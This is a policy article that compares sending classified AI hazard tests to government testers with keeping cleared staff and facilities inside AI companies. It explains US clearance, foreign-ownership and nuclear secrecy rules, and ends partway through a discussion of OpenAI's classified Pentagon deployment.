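# Security-cleared staff and sites inside AI companies as an alternative to sending hazard tests to government

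## How AI hazard tests reach cleared experts, and the proposal to bring them in-house

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, partly to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon or carry out a serious attack. This judgment is called a hazard assessment. Much of it relies on public knowledge. A chemist, for example, can compare a model's answer about a toxic compound with the published literature. But some answers can only be checked against government secrets. If a model gives a specific, confident answer about the design of a nuclear weapon, a tester at the company cannot look up whether it is right. A government physicist who knows cannot simply confirm it, because doing so would reveal the secret.

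AI companies usually handle hazard tests that involve classified information through external escalation. Their own uncleared staff screen the model, then pass the sensitive questions or the model itself to cleared government experts. The alternative is in-house clearance, in which the company employs government-cleared staff at a government-approved site, and those staff make the sensitive judgment or share in it.

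Classified information is information that a government has decided to protect because its release would damage national security. The United States grades it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much damage officials expect. Nuclear weapons information has a separate US legal category, Restricted Data, which the law treats as classified no matter who produces it. A personnel clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person may see a particular item only if a specific task requires it, so an engineer with a Top Secret clearance for satellite work may not read about warheads without a task that requires it. Companies also need a facility clearance, and separate permission to store classified information on their premises.

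### External escalation, step by step

Two federal channels matter most for AI developers in the United States. One runs through a small testing center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The center was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier, which brought the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre release access to AI models*. NIST said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, but it gave no breakdown,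 so it is unclear how many involved classified material.

The other channel covers only cyberattacks. President Trump created it on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for developers to submit models to that process.

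Both channels begin at the company, where staff without clearances write questions from open sources, put them to the model and look for answers that seem to go further than the public literature. Because these testers don't know the classified information, they may escalate a fluent but wrong answer or miss a dull-looking sentence that a weapons expert would have flagged. Screening can also create a legal problem. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warned that a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber evaluation could release controlled information to the person running it. That warning concerns export controls, a separate body of law from classification, but classified information could reach a tester in the same way, through the model's answers.

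The company then hands over either the model's answers or the model itself. Experts who receive the answers can judge only answers to questions the company thought to ask, while those who receive the model can ask their own, including follow-up questions they would never put in writing to an uncleared colleague. According to NIST, developers frequently give the center versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This makes sense because, when a model refuses every question about weapons, experts learn little about what it could explain to someone who got past the refusals.

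For cyber, the executive order allows the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", a group of early users that the developer and the government choose together to help protect critical infrastructure. General release may come later. Access is subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property protections, which companies have reason to care about. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observed that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors, and that participating companies may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of their own adversarial tests.

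Where the government runs its tests depends on the hazard. NIST wrote that the May agreements "support testing in classified environments", and that evaluators from across government may take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that the center convenes. But the center's own mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to "lead unclassified evaluations". The page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks the center should focus on. It doesn't list nuclear weapons, though the center is supposed to coordinate with the Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for them. Most likely, CAISSI is the point of contact for companies and other agencies supply the classified information.

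For cyber, Trump's AI executive order divides the roles explicitly and gives the decisive one to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The NSA's director, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials, determines whether a model's cyber capabilities are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model". A classified benchmarking process sets the threshold. Merve Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that the secrecy has a purpose, because a public benchmark would let adversaries work out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

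External escalation is weakest at the last step, returning results to the company. Trump instructed the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which lets the agencies decide how much to share. Hickok supposed that participating companies will learn how their own models score, but thought the people who built the model might not if they lack clearances. The details are hard to check because the finished framework was still confidential when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September 2026.

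In the least helpful case, government experts review fifty answers and tell the company only that the model is a concern. They don't say which answers worried them, because that would confirm which ones were correct. The company's engineers must then either guess what to fix or train the model to refuse the whole topic, which would make it less useful to students and reactor engineers. The standard remedy is a tear-line product, a version of the classified findings with the secrets removed so that uncleared people can use it. Its usefulness depends on how much of the finding is left, and when the finding is whether an answer is correct, that may itself be the secret.

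The developer still decides whether to release the model after the review. Section 3 ends with a clause that rules out reading it as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The Congressional Research Service noted that under a voluntary design, major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find what matters. At least one major developer has taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that his company had submitted its Astra model and, according to CBS News, called the process "productive".

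### The testing center since October 2026

External escalation depends on the people who receive the tests, and the civilian recipients in government had a difficult year. The change of name was the least of their difficulties. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reported that in late September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", while keeping the existing legal definition for the time being. The center kept at least one important role. In late November NIST still presented it as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing, as it had in May.

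The center's staffing and reporting lines are a bigger concern. In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that it had no permanent head and that the head of NIST was leading it temporarily on top of his own job. Two former officials told AP that the center's connection to the White House had also changed, and that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political pressure on the findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring more prominence and money. Both views are speculative so far. CAISI, as the center is known, is short of money. It receives $10 million a year, which AP put at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, put the British body's funding somewhat lower, at almost six times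 CAISI's, and its staff at more than three times CAISI's.

Outsiders can also see less of the center's work than they could in the spring. Within a week of the May announcement, the Commerce Department took its page about the three new agreements off its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June, Transformer reported, the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. Two people familiar with the testing said it continued. Some of the center's work is still public. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and a separate NIST news list from November includes new guidance from the center on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and evaluation.

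Transformer compared the American center unfavorably with the UK's AI Security Institute, based on the safety reports that companies publish with their models. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American center. But companies could not publish findings that rest on classified information in any detail, so the absence may reflect secrecy as much as a lack of skill. The public record therefore offers little help in judging how well the American channel works.

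Further changes may come from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It was given 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity and how AI companies report breaches, so its advice is due in early 2027.

### Four positions on a scale

People who agree on "bringing the cleared work in-house" may want companies set up in quite different ways. The options can be ordered by how far classified information would spread within the company.

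| Position | What company staff can see | Where the sensitive test takes place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cleared staff | Unclassified verdicts and tear-line products | In government |
| A few cleared liaisons | Classified findings, for the liaisons only, at an approved place outside the company | In government, with liaisons able to advise |
| A cleared team at a cleared site | Whatever reference material the government releases to the team | At the company, by the team alone or with government experts |
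| A developer cleared throughout | Classified material for anyone whose task requires it | At the company, as part of ordinary development |

A company with no cleared staff relies entirely on external escalation, sending its hazard tests to government. Cleared liaisons improve the feedback it gets back. A liaison can sit in a government room, hear which answers caused concern and ask questions about them, but is not allowed to repeat what was said to uncleared engineers at the company. The liaison can still suggest that a line of work deserves another week or that a fix misses the point, though a sufficiently precise hint would itself be a disclosure.

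Moving from liaisons to a cleared team at a cleared site is the large step, because the secrets, or the part of them needed for the test, are then held at the company. This is where in-house clearance properly begins. The team can put a question to the model, check the answer against the classified reference and ask again the same afternoon. But its members may tell the rest of the company only what they could have put into a tear-line product, so the hard problem of external escalation remains, now between the team and its colleagues.

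Removing that wall would require clearing everyone who trains the model or works on its safeguards, though need-to-know rules would still limit who reads what. The model might have to stay on classified systems if it had learned from classified material. Such a company would resemble a weapons laboratory more than any AI company that sells to the public. It would also have to decide what to do about its foreign employees. Homeland Security News Wire cited a report that administration officials had floated barring foreign employees at US laboratories from access to frontier models, and that industry objections had kept the idea out of the June order.

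A company at any point on this scale can keep sending its models to the government, so having cleared staff and replacing government tests are separate choices. The NSA could still run its own benchmark on the models of a company with a cleared team in San Francisco, and a government that shares secrets with a company would probably want to check how the company uses them.

### Seeing the secret, running the test, deciding what follows

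Much of the confusion about in-house clearance comes from treating three powers as one: seeing secret information, running tests, and deciding whether a model is released, given new safeguards or withheld. A liaison, for example, can see a secret without running any test. Company engineers could operate the model without seeing the secret, while a government expert in another room grades the answers. The people who decide what happens to the model may have neither seen the secret nor run the test.

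A clearance only lets a person see secrets, and only those they need to know. Whether cleared employees also run the test depends on an agreement with the agency that owns the secrets. Law and corporate authority, not the clearance, determine what happens after the test. A cleared tester who finds something alarming has only the power over a release that the company gave the job, which might be a veto or just a way to report the finding.

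Under Executive Order 14409, the government holds the secret benchmark, runs the assessment, and shares results as it sees fit. The developer still decides whether to release the model, at least formally.

In June 2026, the government showed that it could in effect halt a model by using export law, even without a licensing regime for AI. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, a Commerce Department bureau told Anthropic that it would need a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models anywhere, or to release them to any foreign person, including one inside the United States. Because Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, it suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the controls on June 30, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

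The government's own testers seem to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer reports that the center tested the model days before it went offline and that its director was briefed on the technical capabilities, but that a contest for influence among people with access to the president determined the outcome. The center was similarly peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. This account rests partly on unnamed sources and on what "appears" to have happened, and the people involved may remember it differently. If it is broadly right, better-informed testers would not obviously have changed the result, whether they worked in government or at Anthropic, because the people who decided were not waiting for the test. This weakens a hope that people have for both arrangements.

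In-house clearance could do harm if it leaves a developer in sole charge of testing its own product. When sensitive tests are sent outside the company, the developer decides on release but someone else runs the tests. If cleared employees take over the tests and the government stops running its own, the developer sees the evidence, judges the results and decides on release. If the government keeps testing, or keeps the authority to mark the answers, the developer gains access to the evidence but little else. Two companies with identical cleared teams could therefore have very different powers, depending on the government's role.

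### Who has asked for clearances, and why

AI companies and the government have both shown interest in more clearances or more vetting. The reasons they gave mostly concern theft and espionage.

In a March 2025 submission to the White House, written while the administration was preparing its AI Action Plan, Anthropic asked the government to expedite security clearances for people in the industry. It did not ask to replace government tests, though this is the example people are most likely to misread that way. Anthropic made the request as part of its proposals on securing AI laboratories, which aim to keep models and their secrets from foreign spies. Cleared staff can receive intelligence about who is trying to break in, which is a good reason to want clearances but implies nothing about who should judge a model's knowledge of weapons.

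National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued on June 5, 2026, directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. Homeland Security News Wire singled out one form of help listed in the memorandum, "assisting with personnel vetting", and argued that the government should publish a risk-based framework for it so that foreign employees can keep doing sensitive work. Such vetting is a background check that helps a company decide whom to trust with its own unreleased models. It need not lead to a clearance, and the foreign employees the article wanted to protect are unlikely to receive one. The Congressional Research Service thought that cooperation under the memorandum could also include joint testing. This is closer to the proposal to bring hazard tests in-house, but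 it adds company staff to a government effort, so the government would still be involved.

OpenAI has, if anything, favored government testing over bringing the tests in-house. By August 2026 it had asked policymakers to give the federal testing center more money and support, AP reported. Altman said in September that working closely with the American and British safety institutes would become more important as models improve. OpenAI would have little reason to lobby for a better-funded government tester if it wanted to do the government's tests itself.

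In these statements, neither Anthropic, OpenAI nor the administration argued that cleared employees should take over the sensitive judgment from the government, though somebody may have made that case in full elsewhere, perhaps less publicly than in a White House submission. The critics AP quoted in November objected to self-policing in general rather than to this idea specifically, after Trump had asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" in a voluntary pact that September. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, said that letting laboratories police their own models while the government's role is unclear weakens independent checks. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing would play if the largest companies set up internal evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators.

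Neither of them mentioned clearances, which make Koepke's question harder. A rich AI company can already outbid the government for computing power and most kinds of technical talent, but it cannot buy access to classified information. For the hazards discussed here, that access is the main reason to send a model to the government.

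## What personnel and facility clearances require of an AI company

A company that wants to check a model's answers against classified information on its own premises needs separate approvals for each person involved, for the company itself, and for the place where it will keep the information. Most of the rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), a manual for contractors that forms Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Five agencies enforce it, including the Pentagon and the Department of Energy. The Pentagon leaves the daily work to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which also carries out most of the government's background investigations.

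### Clearing a person

Only an employer can request a clearance, and only when access to classified information is essential to a task under a classified contract. "Contract" here includes licenses, grants and other agreements. Under the NISPOM, companies must keep requests to the minimum their work needs and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees", so an AI company can't have researchers cleared just in case a classified question comes up. It can start the process before a recruit's first day if the recruit has accepted a written offer and will begin work within 45 days of being cleared.

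The candidate then proves US citizenship with original documents, gives fingerprints and fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about their life and contacts. The company's security officer checks that the form is complete and may not use it for anything else, so a manager should never learn about an employee's debts from it.

A lighter background investigation covers access up to Secret, and a deeper one covers Top Secret and the most closely held intelligence. Both start with automated record checks, followed by interviews if something needs explaining. Some agencies add a polygraph. Government adjudicators weigh the results against a common set of guidelines and tell the company whether the person is eligible. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) pointed to drug use as a particular obstacle for technology workers, since the standards may disqualify people from places like Silicon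 Valley or discourage them from applying.

An eligible employee still can't read anything classified until they have signed a non-disclosure agreement before a witness. The agreement is with the US government, not the employer, so a manager at the company can't release a cleared tester from it, even if the engineers urgently need to know what a hazard test found.

Checks continue after a clearance is granted. The government used to reinvestigate people about every five years. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated checks raise an alert when, for example, an arrest appears in a police database. About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs, a trade publication. Employers complained to DCSA that they have no reliable timetable for resolving alerts. Someone with an open alert often keeps working, but a move to a new contract or program can be held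 up.

### How long a clearance takes

According to DCSA's latest figures for contractors, which ClearanceJobs reported from a meeting of an industry advisory committee, an initial Top Secret clearance takes 243 days and an initial Secret clearance takes 197. More than half of each wait comes after the investigation, while the case is being decided. A Top Secret case takes 20 days to open, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide, and a Secret case takes 21, 59 and 117.

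Other official numbers look much better. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gave 60 days for investigations at the higher level and 40 at the lower, but those figures cover only the investigation, and only the fastest 90 percent of cases. DCSA's newer numbers average every case, so comparing them with older ones doesn't show how much the process has slowed. Government-wide averages for the whole process are also a poor guide, because they include a very large number of military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026). None of these statistics deserves complete trust. GAO, Congress's audit office, noted that a 2023 inspector general's review of seven intelligence organizations had found several recording their processing times inaccurately.

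A security officer might tell an AI company's management to plan on a wait of six to eight months, and longer for access to sensitive intelligence, for which LawAI gave a range of six months to over a year. The government can shorten the wait by granting temporary eligibility, normally for no more than a year, while the full investigation continues, but a temporary Secret clearance doesn't give access to nuclear weapons information. Hiring people who are already cleared is a better shortcut. The Performance Accountability Council put the time to accept someone's existing vetting within the Pentagon at about two days. A developer in a hurry would probably recruit from defense contractors and national laboratories before it tried to clear its own researchers.

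### Clearing the company

A company can't apply for its own facility clearance. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and the company must need classified access to meet a legitimate government requirement. A developer's wish to test its own product more thoroughly doesn't count as such a requirement, so an agency has to want the work done.

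A company can establish that need through a cooperative research and development agreement instead of a purchase contract. The NISPOM also covers these agreements, under which a federal laboratory shares staff, facilities or equipment with a private partner but gives it no money. In principle, such an agreement with a nuclear weapons laboratory could support a clearance for hazard testing if the laboratory's parent agency decided that the company's staff needed to see the reference material.

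The company must also be organized under US law and located in the United States. Google DeepMind's London headquarters could not hold an American facility clearance, although Google's American entities could. The government considers a parent company and its subsidiary separately, so a developer could put its cleared work into a subsidiary. If the government decides that the parent also needs a clearance, that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's.

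Three officials must hold clearances at the company's level, and the NISPOM requires them to be US citizens except in exceptional circumstances:

- The senior management official answers for the cleared facility and can't delegate that accountability to a subordinate. In a small company this is usually the chief executive.
- The facility security officer runs the protection of classified information from day to day.
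- The insider-threat official runs a program that gathers and reports signs that an employee might leak, steal or sabotage. The same person may also be the security officer.

The overseeing agency then looks at everyone else with power over the company, such as directors and large shareholders. It can insist that they be cleared too, or let the board formally exclude them. To exclude someone, the board must affirm that the person won't see classified information and isn't in a position to harm the company's performance of classified contracts. A founder who controls the research budget might find the second condition hard to meet.

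Once cleared, the company must inspect itself at least once a year, and the senior official must certify the result in writing. The government also reviews the company, sometimes without notice. The company may not use its facility clearance in advertising or promotion, so a developer couldn't use the label "government-cleared" in a model launch to reassure the public about its tests.

Managing clearances and secure facilities takes specialist staff. OpenAI's *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO*, a job notice for a security officer in San Francisco, called for at least five years in industrial security and an active Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence, at a salary of $203,000 to $275,000 plus equity. The duties included building and accrediting secure facilities, managing personnel clearances and supporting an insider-threat program. The notice tied the job to OpenAI's work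 for government customers and did not mention hazard testing, but a testing team would need the same arrangements.

A lighter option is a limited clearance, which an agency can sponsor for a single, narrowly defined contract or circumstance. The agency must explain the compelling need and formally accept the risk of the limitation. For a company that wants to run one kind of hazard test, this seems a better fit than a general clearance that lets it compete for defense work.

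### What foreign owners have to give up

The overseeing agency also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), which means a foreign interest has the power to direct the company in a way that could expose classified information or disrupt classified work. A company under FOCI can't be cleared until it has removed or mitigated that power to the agency's satisfaction.

The agency can look at a company's foreign loans, contracts and income as well as its ownership. It can ask the company to change a loan agreement, reduce its dependence on foreign revenue or separate its classified business from the rest. For foreign shareholdings, the NISPOM describes five main instruments, which place progressively tighter limits on the owner's control.

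| Instrument | Foreign owner's position | What the owner gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board resolution | Has too few votes to elect a director and no right to a board seat | Any access to classified information, as the board certifies each year |
| Security control agreement | Has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | Access to classified information without authorization; the board must include at least one cleared US citizen as an outside director |
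| Special security agreement | Effectively owns or controls the company | A majority on the board, though the owner keeps a direct voice in the business |
| Proxy agreement | Usually owns or controls the company | Voting rights, which pass to cleared US citizens whom the government approves |
| Voting trust | Usually owns or controls the company | Voting rights and legal title to the shares, which pass to trustees |

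Under a proxy agreement or a voting trust, the foreign owner still receives the financial benefit. The agreement may also let the owner approve a few large decisions, such as a merger, a sale of the company's main assets or a bankruptcy filing. Otherwise the proxy holders or trustees run the company independently. They must have had no earlier involvement with the company or the owner.

If a foreign owner gives up control through a proxy agreement or a voting trust, the arrangement does not limit what the company may see. If the owner keeps a voice under a special security agreement, the government must normally find that giving the company access to the most protected categories serves the national interest. These categories include Top Secret material and Restricted Data, and the Energy Department must agree to access to the latter. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, Congress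 removed the need for a national interest finding for some companies with owners in close allied countries.

Unless a board resolution is enough, the company must also set up a permanent security committee of cleared directors. The committee meets with the overseeing agency at least once a year. The agency may also require networks separate from the foreign owner's and a plan for keeping foreign employees and visitors away from information they aren't authorized to see. At an AI company, where researchers are used to searching each other's code and documents, that plan could be more disruptive than the change to the board.

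### Rooms and computers

Under the NISPOM, a company approved to store classified information may keep it only in approved safes, vaults and specially built rooms. The company may add alarms, with cleared staff at the monitoring station and guards who respond within a set time. It must inventory Top Secret documents every year, and two authorized people must take part in destroying one. Rooms for sensitive intelligence, usually called SCIFs, must meet a stricter standard, Intelligence Community Directive 705.

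Computers that handle classified information need their own authorization from a government official, and a cleared employee to manage their security. Whether a hazard test needs such computers, and how many, depends on what the testers type. Suppose a tester asks the ordinary model an unclassified question, prints the answer and takes it into the vault to compare with a secret reference. The tester's notes on which lines are correct will probably be classified, but the company's main servers need not hold any of the reference material. If the tester instead puts a secret value into the prompt to see whether the model confirms it, the prompt and the logs that record it are classified. The company then needs a copy of the model on an authorized classified system. For a frontier model, that means a lot of specialized hardware in an approved room, which can be slow to arrange.

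The first method is cheaper but gives testers less freedom, because they can't follow up a promising answer with a question that contains a secret.

### Why nuclear questions are a separate case

Most American secrets are classified by an official's decision under an executive order, but Restricted Data is classified under a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Energy Department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (Federal Register, 2018) explains that the Act gives the department authority over this information across the whole government.

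An AI company also needs separate approval for access to Restricted Data, which only the Energy Department, the Pentagon, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and NASA can grant, each for the information it controls. The Energy Department's access authorizations, L and Q, rest on roughly the same investigations as Secret and Top Secret clearances. Even with one of these, a person may need further certification for particular categories of weapons data. The Pentagon has a separate category for information about how the components of a nuclear weapon work, and restricts it to the absolute minimum number of employees. Someone checking a worrying answer from an AI model would want to compare it with this kind of information.

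Under the NISPOM's rules for ordinary secrets, information that a contractor originates outside a classified contract can be classified only if the contractor drew on classified information it had already seen and the government owns, produces or controls the new information to some degree. A new cyberattack worked out by a model trained on public data would not normally meet that test.

The Energy Department may classify privately generated nuclear information as Restricted Data, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can do so, in writing, and the department must publish a notice, though the notice need not reveal any details. This procedure may have changed, because FindLaw's text dates from January 2025 and eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* recorded changes to that part of the regulations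 in July 2026.

The department has rarely used this power. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, first described a uranium enrichment process called SILEX as the only case. It corrected this after the head of the department's classification office recalled at least one more, involving a similar laser technology. Both cases concerned processes that private parties had developed, which differ considerably from a paragraph that a chatbot assembled from old physics papers.

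Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* argued that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data in violation of the Atomic Energy Act, with a high chance of liability even if the model drew only on public sources. The main precedent is *United States v. Progressive*, a 1979 case in which the government won a temporary order against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb whose author said he had relied on public information. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court settled the question. A cautious lawyer might therefore consider "high chance" too confident, but the legal risk is real enough that a company would not want to publish the transcript.

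Clearing staff for nuclear work adds a review requirement. Under the NISPOM, anyone with access to Restricted Data must submit material that potentially contains it to a person trained as a classifier, even if the material came from the open literature. A cleared tester who reads an odd answer about implosion may therefore have to mark it, protect it and send it for review, while an uncleared colleague who sees the same answer has no such duty under the manual. Because a model can produce thousands of answers in an afternoon, the classifier could have a heavy workload.

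### Which requirement binds first

An AI developer cannot apply for clearances unless an agency that wants it to have access sponsors it. This requirement comes before any questions about its researchers' citizenship or its investors. Once the developer has a sponsor, the next obstacle depends mostly on how much of the company needs to be cleared.

The main rule for staff is that only U.S. citizens can hold an ordinary clearance. The government can give a limited authorization to a non-citizen with rare and urgently needed skills when no suitable American is readily available, but this never covers Top Secret material, intelligence or Restricted Data. It also covers only information that the government may release to the person's own country, so a Chinese researcher could presumably see very little classified material.

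The citizenship requirement for personnel clearances matters a great deal in AI. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cited an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The share who aren't citizens must be smaller, because many people born abroad have become citizens and some Americans study abroad. Figures for individual companies aren't public. LawAI wrote only that non-citizens are a "significant portion" of AI experts in America.

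Even so, a developer can meet the citizenship requirement with a small team. If 700 of its 1,000 researchers were foreign citizens, which is too pessimistic an assumption, it could still choose ten cleared testers from the other 300 or hire them from outside. But the person who best understands a particular safeguard may be among the 700, and the cleared testers can't tell that colleague exactly what went wrong. The requirement is close to prohibitive for a developer that wants everyone who trains the model to be cleared, because the developer would have to move hundreds of people off their work or do without them.

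Foreign investment is harder to quantify. The share of a company's money that came from abroad would be a poor measure because the requirements depend on votes, board seats and other means of influence. A company might need only a board resolution if a foreign fund had invested billions of dollars but held a small stake with no right to a board seat. If the fund had a board seat, the company would probably need a security control agreement. The stricter arrangements are for companies that foreign investors effectively control, which is unlikely where American founders and investors hold most of the votes.

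FOCI could still cause trouble for a developer that raises money often. The company must update its disclosure form whenever its foreign ties change significantly, and a new investor with unusual rights, or a large foreign contract or loan, could reopen an agreement it thought was finished. Under these rules, though, I expect investors to be a smaller problem for most American developers than their researchers' nationality, which a company can't renegotiate as it can an investor's rights.

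### Clearing people without clearing the company

An agency can also clear individuals without clearing their employer. The NISPOM expressly leaves agencies free to give their own classified information to any individual they designate, under other rules. For example, a consultant who works directly for an agency goes through that agency's process, even if their regular job is elsewhere.

The best-known route for the private sector is Executive Order 13549, which President Obama signed in 2010. It lets federal agencies sponsor clearances for people outside the federal government, including company staff who help protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and communications. These clearances normally go no higher than Secret, but the sponsoring agency can approve a higher level for someone with a demonstrated need. A later program under Executive Order 13691 lets the Department of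 Homeland Security (DHS) clear people in designated infrastructure programs and share classified cybersecurity information with them. DHS does much of the work that a company's own security officer would otherwise do.

Both routes suit a liaison better than a testing team. Clearing a few individuals this way avoids most of the corporate requirements, including rearranging foreign owners' rights, but it doesn't create a place to run classified tests.

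Britain also clears people and premises separately. UK Security Vetting, a government body, checks individuals, usually through a Security Check for regular access to SECRET material and Developed Vetting for TOP SECRET. A company that must hold such material on its own site needs a Facility Security Clearance, long known as List X status, and again needs a sponsor. Nationality is less of a barrier, since a Security Check normally requires about five years of UK residence and doesn't always require a British passport, though some posts and some information are reserved for British nationals. A London laboratory might therefore be able to get more of its foreign researchers cleared than a San Francisco one. Those researchers could still receive American nuclear secrets only under an agreement between the two governments.

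### What a clearance does not confer

To test its models for nuclear hazards, a company would need people who already understand nuclear weapons, because a clearance doesn't make a machine-learning engineer better at spotting a workable warhead design. Most of those people probably learned the subject at a weapons laboratory or in the armed forces.

The contract must identify which classified information the work involves, and the agency responsible for especially sensitive categories decides for itself whether to grant access. Cleared experts therefore cannot demand to see whatever would help them.

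Cleared staff also have no power to declassify anything. Under the NISPOM, a contractor must ask the government before removing a document's classification markings, even if its printed declassification date has passed. Information that leaks onto the internet remains classified, and a company must notify the overseeing agency if an employee downloads it. It isn't obvious how that rule applies to a developer whose software copies much of the public web to train a model.

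If cleared testers think a finding has been classified without good reason, they can challenge the classification. Their company first asks the contracting agency to correct it, then files a formal written challenge. After 120 days without a response, the company may appeal to an interagency panel. Until someone rules in the company's favor, the testers must keep the finding from the engineers who could act on it.

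## What cleared staff at AI companies do today

OpenAI and Anthropic both do classified work, and most of what they have published about it concerns the government as a customer. When a weapons laboratory or military command runs a model on a classified network, the developer's staff have to install it, fix it and explain its unexpected behavior. They need clearances to enter the building and read the error messages. In-house hazard testing would instead use clearances to assess the developer's own model.

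A clearance granted for customer work doesn't authorize hazard testing, though one employee could do both. Suppose an engineer maintains a model for scientists who study plutonium. The need-to-know rule lets her read what the maintenance requires, but she may not use what she learns to grade a commercial chatbot's answers about bombs unless the agency responsible for the information approves that task too. A company could therefore have hundreds of cleared employees and still be unable to run a classified hazard test.

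### OpenAI at Los Alamos

In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers from the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. Many of the planned uses were in open science, such as treating disease and protecting the power grid, but OpenAI also agreed to support the laboratories' nuclear security work.

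For the nuclear work, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety consultations with its security-cleared researchers. It is unclear from the wording whether those researchers also review use cases or only advise on safety.

Venado moved to a classified network in 2025. By August it was running OpenAI's o3 model for work that would include studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats" (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The laboratory's announcement doesn't mention OpenAI's cleared researchers, so it doesn't show what they did after the move.

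This arrangement serves a customer, and OpenAI has not described it as a test of the model. A review of use cases considers whether laboratory scientists, who already have the secrets, should use the model for a particular job, while a hazard assessment measures what the model could tell someone who doesn't have them. The two could overlap in practice, since an OpenAI researcher who watched weapons scientists work with o3 might learn a good deal about which parts of the physics it gets right.

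The same announcement mentions an earlier project that did concern hazards. OpenAI had worked with Los Alamos and its wet labs, where scientists handle real biological materials, to assess whether advanced models could help someone create a bioweapon. OpenAI expected the new partnership to lead to broader safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company did not say that clearances played a part in the earlier project, and a government laboratory shared the work, so this is not an example of in-house clearance either.

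### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement to deploy its models in classified environments at the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out three "red lines" that bar using the models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI said it would protect these red lines partly by having cleared engineers work alongside the customer, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". Alignment researchers study how to make a model behave as its developers intend.

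OpenAI published some of the contract's wording along with its own explanation. These describe the company's powers in some detail but barely mention the powers of its cleared employees.

OpenAI wrote that running the models in the cloud would let it verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines. It would do this partly with classifiers, which are programs that sort a model's inputs or outputs and can flag suspicious ones. In the published text, OpenAI doesn't say whether a cleared researcher can read a flagged conversation or sees only a count of the flags. This matters because a request that looks suspicious on its own may look harmless to someone who has read the ten before it.

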